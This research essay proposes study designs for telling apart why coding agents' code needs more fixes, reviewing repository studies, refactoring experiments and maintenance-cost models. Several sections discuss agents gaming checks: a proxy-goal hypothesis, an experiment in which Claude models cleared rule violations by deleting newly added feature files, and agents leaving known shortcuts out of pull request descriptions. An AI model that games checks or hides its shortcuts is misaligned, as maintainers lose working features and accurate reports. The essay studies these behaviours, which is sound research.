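Existing repository studies can suggest that agents' code needs more fixes, but not why. The design proposed here could better separate the four explanations. Nobody has run it, but researchers have already used most of its methods for other purposes.

### Comparing faults in well-tested and poorly tested code

If agents work on whatever the tests check, their faults should be concentrated where the tests are weak. The obvious study would therefore compare faults in agents' and people's code, and check whether the gap between them is wider in poorly tested code than in well-tested code.

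However, that gap would widen even if nobody pursued a proxy goal. Suppose agents introduce faults in 20% of their changes and people in 10% of theirs, in every area of the code. Tests catch 75% of faults in one area and 25% in another, and developers fix whatever the tests catch.

| | Agents' changes | People's changes | Gap, points | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty before testing | 20% | 10% | 10 | 2 |
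| Still faulty, well-tested code | 5% | 2.5% | 2.5 | 2 |
| Still faulty, poorly tested code | 15% | 7.5% | 7.5 | 2 |

The gap triples because the weaker tests let through three times as many faults from both groups. The ratio stays at 2, and only a higher ratio in poorly tested code would count in favour of the proxy explanation. (Many studies report odds ratios instead. In this example the odds ratio would rise from 2.05 to 2.18 although nobody's behaviour had changed.)

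A rising ratio could also have innocent causes. Poorly tested code may be harder to work on. If the difficulty raised agents' initial fault rate to 30% and people's to 12%, then 22.5% and 9% of changes would still be faulty after testing, a ratio of 2.5, which would fit the capability explanation. Good tests might also catch a larger share of agents' faults than of people's, say 85% against 75%. The ratio would then be only 1.2 in well-tested code and 2 elsewhere. An honest agent could produce this pattern if it learned from test results what an experienced maintainer already knew. Researchers would need to compare changes of similar difficulty, judged by their size, the type of task and the files' history of faults.

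Researchers would also need to compare agents and people within the same projects. *Testing with Coding Agents* shows how much this can matter. Across all its repositories, 60.1% of agent pull requests and 59.4% of human ones changed test code. But within the same repository and for changes of equal size, the odds that a pull request changed test code were 1.65 times as high for agents.

To find out which code is well tested, researchers can run a project's tests and record which lines they execute. Dipongkor, Baral and colleagues did this in *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), after removing the agents' own tests. The existing tests executed 61.5% of the lines agents had changed in Java projects, but 27.0% in Python projects. In 64.8% of the Python pull requests, they executed none of the changed lines. This measure can overstate how well code is tested, because a test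 can run the shop's refund function without checking the amount. Researchers could also plant small faults and count how many the tests catch. That would be slower, but it would directly estimate the 75% and 25% in the example.

### Projects that add a new check

A stronger design would follow projects that introduce a new automatic check, such as a rule that blocks functions with a complexity above 10. If the proxy explanation is right, the complexity scores of agents' code will improve while related qualities that nobody checks stay poor or get worse. Because projects add such checks at different dates, researchers could reuse the staggered difference-in-differences design that He et al. and Agarwal et al. used to study the adoption of AI tools. *Quality Gatekeepers* (2021), a study of automated code reviewers, describes earlier research on what happened when projects adopted style checkers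 and test coverage tools.

People working in the same projects provide a second comparison. The invented figures below show how many of every 100 code changes have each problem. The effect is how much that number rises or falls after the new check, minus how much it rises or falls over the same months in projects without the check.

| | Before | After | Change elsewhere | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
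| Overly complex functions (checked), agents | 20 | 8 | 0 | −12 |
| Overly complex functions (checked), people | 15 | 6 | 0 | −9 |
| Copied code (unchecked), agents | 10 | 17 | +1 | +6 |
| Copied code (unchecked), people | 8 | 10 | +1 | +1 |

Agents and people both reduce the number of overly complex functions by 60%, but agents start copying much more code, while people copy only slightly more. The proxy explanation predicts this pattern. If people's copying had risen as much as the agents', the likely cause would be something that affects both groups, such as a badly designed rule or the ordinary temptation to satisfy a checker.

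A rule that blocks bad code improves what gets merged without changing how anyone writes code, just as the tests did in the fault example. The study should therefore examine the first version of each pull request, before the project's check has run on it. Researchers should also choose in advance which unchecked qualities to measure, since with enough measures, something will get worse by chance. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a review of techniques for improving the quality of AI-written code, found that most studies measured only the quality they targeted, so they could not detect side effects on other qualities.

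A study could usefully track outdated tests that still pass, because a project's automatic checks would miss them. *Testing with Coding Agents* cites a benchmark on which agents repaired failing tests, which those checks would flag, but did worst on tests that still passed but no longer checked the updated behaviour.

A team that adds a new check, such as a complexity rule, may also start reviewing code more strictly or switch to a newer agent around the same time. The agent can also learn something from the rule about what the team wants, so the instruction explanation predicts some improvement too, but that improvement should extend to related qualities.

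### Experiments that changed what agents could see

The closest experiment to this design is *From Cosmetic to Structural* (Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg, 2026). An agent running an open Qwen model reorganised 24,620 short programs, once on its own judgement and once with a tool from CodeScene. The tool lists a file's code smells and gives the file a CodeHealth score from 1 to 10, where higher is better. The agent never had access to the tests.

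| Share of runs, without / with the tool | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeHealth improved | 30.6% / 69.6% | 46.9% / 81.8% | 43.0% / 77.2% |
| Program passed all tests | 62.1% / 59.8% | 77.2% / 68.6% | 82.4% / 78.7% |

With the tool, the visible score improved far more often and the hidden tests passed less often, as the proxy explanation predicts. But the details suggest limited skill more than a proxy goal. The agent mostly split up long functions, which is riskier than the renaming it favoured without the tool. The extra failures were concentrated in the messiest files, where such changes are hardest. In Java, cases of functions with too many arguments rose from 1,080 to 4,825, but the tool reports that smell too, so the agent wasn't neglecting an unreported problem. In C++, the connection to the tool failed in 575 runs, more than enough to account for the small drop in passes.

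The agent also had instructions to keep going while the tool still reported smells, so it was partly following them. Nobody gave human programmers the same task. Borg works for both CodeScene and Lund University.

Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, varied the check itself. She planted violations of project rules, such as console output where a project forbids it, in 25 pull requests that each added a feature. Claude models then tried to repair the violations, five times per pull request in each condition. Some runs removed the violation by deleting a newly added file, which also removed some or all of the feature. The table shows how many of the 125 runs per condition did this.

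| | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5.5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No checker | 13 | 31 | 44 |
| Checker reports violations | 19 | 29 | 17 |
| Checker also reports deleted files | 7 | 2 | 0 |

Once the checker reported deletions, the models nearly always kept the feature, and Sonnet and Fable repaired almost all the violations, so they evidently had the skill to do both. Fable deleted features most often when it had no checker, so the checker can't have created the incentive to delete them. From a deletion report, the agent also learns that the feature should stay, which it may not have known. Wynter's company sells the checker, so it has a financial interest in the result.

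### Whether agents mention known shortcuts

The study should also record whether agents disclose their shortcuts in pull requests, because an agent that leaves out a shortcut it knows about differs from one that never noticed it. Suppose reviewers find 100 shortcuts in agents' pull requests. Of these, 40 appear in the agents' logs, and 10 of those 40 also appear in the descriptions that maintainers read. The overall disclosure rate is 10%, but the 30 shortcuts that the agents knew about and left out are more informative. The agents may simply have missed the other 60.

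Existing measures cover parts of this. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) compares agents' descriptions with their code. This can expose false statements, but a true description can still omit a shortcut. Al Mujahid (2026), in *TODO*, searched 6,540 code comments that mention language models and found 81 in which developers also admitted technical debt, most often postponed testing, incomplete adaptation or poor understanding of the generated code. Such a count rises when developers are more open about debt, as well as when there is more of it.

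The study would need a human baseline, because people often leave out trade-offs too. *How Do Coding Agents Optimize Software and Report Performance Validation?* (2026) found that both agents and people seldom discussed trade-offs in pull requests meant to make software faster. Researchers would have to interview people soon after the work instead of reading logs, and people may withhold things in an interview that would appear in an agent's log.

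*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) recommends that agents attach a "confidence card" to each pull request, listing the plan, assumptions, alternatives and known edge cases. Projects could introduce these cards on different dates, allowing another staggered comparison. If agents began to disclose known shortcuts as soon as the card required it, that would suggest their earlier failure to do so was more likely due to a missing instruction than to concealment.

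### Converting debt into hours

More warnings or duplicated lines don't necessarily mean higher costs. Trautsch, Herbold and Grabowski (2021), in *Are automated static analysis tools worth it?*, even found slightly fewer static analysis warnings in files where developers introduced bugs than in the rest of the project, though the difference was negligible. A study of cost has to measure the later work itself:

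extra cost = number of later changes × extra hours per change × cost of an hour

If the shop changes its tax rules four times a year and the duplicated code adds half an hour to each change, the debt adds two hours of work a year, or £120 at £60 an hour. To estimate the extra hours, researchers could pick later changes at random, ask developers to time them, and have other developers make some of the same changes to an equivalent version written by humans.

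The study should also record who does the maintenance. A contributor who submits an agent's patch saves time, but a volunteer maintainer may have to do extra work on it a year later. Even a small amount of extra work could be unfair to the maintainer, and a large amount could lead the maintainer to stop accepting contributions.

Agents may also do the later work, which could reduce the extra hours to a few cents' worth of computing. In Wynter's experiment, Sonnet with the checker cost an average of $0.17 per pull request, not counting licences. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) had agents refactor code repeatedly and found that complexity, code smells and estimated technical debt fell sharply after one pass. Later passes added code and made its parts more dependent on one another, with little further benefit. If one cheap pass removes most of the debt, the debt didn't cost much. But these scores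 don't show whether the next change became easier, and in the Microsoft experiment with residents' case files, clean-up sessions didn't make the next change cheaper overall.

Poor code seems to make more work for agents too, though the measured effect is moderate. *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (Gullstrand Heander, Borg and colleagues, 2026) studied agents reviewing and fixing 465 agent-written pull requests. For each extra point of CodeHealth, the agents used between 3.5% and 6.1% fewer tokens, depending on the model. The typical unhealthy pull request scored 2.8 and the typical healthy one 9.7, so the unhealthy one would take roughly 28% to 54% more tokens. The association disappeared once the researchers adjusted for file size, so the extra tokens may be due to longer files.

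More capable models may also handle poor code better. In *Code for Machines, Not Just Humans* (2026), a Qwen model's refactored programs passed their tests 80.7% of the time when the original code was healthy and 72.2% when it was not. For Claude Sonnet the figures were 86.8% and 84.0%, a difference that could be due to chance. The Sonnet sample was a fifth as large, so the study could have missed a real effect.

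### The claim that poor code takes 124% longer

*Code Red* (Tornhill and Borg, 2022) gives the best-known estimate of how much time poor code takes up. The study sorted 30,737 files from 39 companies' codebases by their CodeHealth scores. Resolving an issue took an average of 7,816 minutes in healthy files, 78% longer in the middle group, and 124% longer (17,545 minutes) in the files with the lowest scores.

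The minutes can include time spent on other things, because the clock runs from when a developer marks an issue as in progress until a commit. If one commit changes several files, each gets the full time. Only 350 files were in the lowest group, and times varied enormously within every group. Files that handle a company's hardest problems may be both messy and slow to change, in which case tidying them would save less time than the figure suggests. Tornhill and Borg acknowledge that their study can't establish causation.

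CodeScene, Tornhill's employer, also has a commercial interest because it sells the tool that calculates the score. All the codebases came from its customers, and the paper doesn't disclose how the researchers selected them.

The study predates coding agents, so it can't show how often agents produce files like those in the lowest group. The added maintenance time depends on that frequency as much as on the 124%. Suppose an issue takes 10 hours in healthy code, and agents' work moves one issue in a hundred from healthy files to the lowest group. Even if poor code health causes the entire 124% increase, the average issue would take only about seven minutes longer. The increase would be far larger if the affected files were ones that developers change every day.

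### Shore's model of maintenance costs

In *You Need AI That Reduces Maintenance Costs*, the software consultant James Shore models how maintenance costs build up. He assumes that each month spent writing code creates 10 days of maintenance in the following year and 5 days in every year after that. Under these assumptions, a team spends more than half its time on maintenance after 31 months. Reaching that point takes 68 months if the code needs half as much maintenance, and 10 months if it needs twice as much.

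In his main scenario, the team adopts an agent after three years. The agent doubles the team's output, and each unit of code costs twice as much to maintain. The gain in productivity is gone within five months, and the team is then worse off than it would have been without the agent. If the agent's code costs no more to maintain than human code, the gain lasts 19 months. The arithmetic behind the scenarios is

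new maintenance work = output × maintenance per unit of code ÷ speed of maintenance

where 1 stands for the level before the agent. The main scenario gives 2 × 2 ÷ 1 = 4. Shore concludes that a team that doubles its output needs code that costs half as much to maintain, because 2 × 0.5 ÷ 1 = 1.

That conclusion assumes that agents leave the speed of maintenance unchanged, at 1. If agents also let the team do maintenance twice as fast, then 2 × 1 ÷ 2 = 1, and the code doesn't need to improve. Shore mentions this possibility at the end of his essay. The speed of maintenance may be the most important number in the model, but nobody has measured it for a whole project over several years.

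The 10 and 5 days are also illustrative. Shore imagines asking 50 developers for their estimates, and says his argument doesn't depend on the exact numbers. The numbers match his experience with startups that called him in because their teams had slowed down, which aren't a typical sample. The model also treats all code as permanent and counts only the share of time left for new work. A team that doubled its output has more software to maintain partly because it has delivered more features, and the model doesn't count the value of those features. The model shows which quantities a study should measure, but it isn't evidence that agents raise maintenance costs.

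### Replaying old issues with agents

*AI Writes Code, Humans Pay the Debt* (Coppola, Esposito and colleagues, 2026), a registered report from September 2026, sets out a different design. Researchers publish the hypotheses and methods of a registered report before they have results, which makes it harder to pick a convenient analysis later. The team plans to take issues that developers of established open-source projects resolved before 2021, restore each project to its state before the fix, and have agents running GLM-5, Qwen3.5 and Kimi K2.5 resolve the same issues. They will then use static analysis to compare the agents' changes with the developers'.

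This mostly rules out selection as an explanation, and the early cut-off keeps AI-written code out of the human group. The study should therefore show clearly whether these agents' fixes score worse than human fixes on the chosen measures.

The result could still be misleading. The study would check that the changed files are valid code but wouldn't require the agents' patches to pass the project's tests, and an incomplete patch may add less technical debt than a complete one. The agents can't look up the project's history, but their models may have seen the original fixes in training, which could make the agents' code look more like human code than it would on a new problem.

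Coppola and colleagues also want to know whether debt builds up faster under agents. They plan to add the differences between agent and human fixes to each project's actual history. If an agent's fix adds two more code smells than the human one and each release contains 50 fixes, the projected gap grows by 100 smells per release. Any steady difference per fix therefore produces a growing gap. In a real project, developers might clean up some of the smells, or the smells might cause further mistakes. The researchers call the projection a first-order approximation and warn against reading it as a causal reconstruction.

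The plan can't show why any difference arises, because it doesn't vary the checks or the requests. A modest extension could do so by replaying each issue several times, randomizing whether the agent sees a complexity check and whether the request asks for maintainable code. Researchers could then measure duplication, which neither the check nor the request would cover. The replays would use realistic old issues and add the random assignment that the staggered design lacks. The staggered design would show whether the same pattern occurs in ordinary work.

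### The data such a study would need

Public repositories lack much of the necessary data. Researchers would need:

- **Prompts and instruction files**, including anything that told the agent about the new check.
- **Model and harness versions.** *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) reports that token use fell from 517,000 to 450,000 between two releases of the Qwen Code harness, in which developers had removed 817 lines of unused code. Without version records, a study could mistake such an update for the effect of a new check.
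- **Agent logs**, to show which checks the agent ran, which shortcuts it noticed and how much of the work it did. Agarwal and colleagues could see that a project had adopted an agent, but not how heavily its developers used it.
- **Private repositories**, since companies may review code differently from open-source projects and may also have records of working time.

Companies sometimes give researchers access to private repositories. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues examined 441 of them, from 27 companies, to develop their classification of AI instruction files. They found that teams never changed 73.8% of these files after adding them, so researchers could often treat a project's written instructions as fixed while studying a new check. Logs and prompts are more sensitive, because they can contain customers' data and show how individual employees work. Companies could run the analysis themselves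 and release only the totals. The researchers would need to publish the analysis in advance, including how they would trace lines and classify fixes, since Rahman and colleagues showed that such choices can reverse a result.
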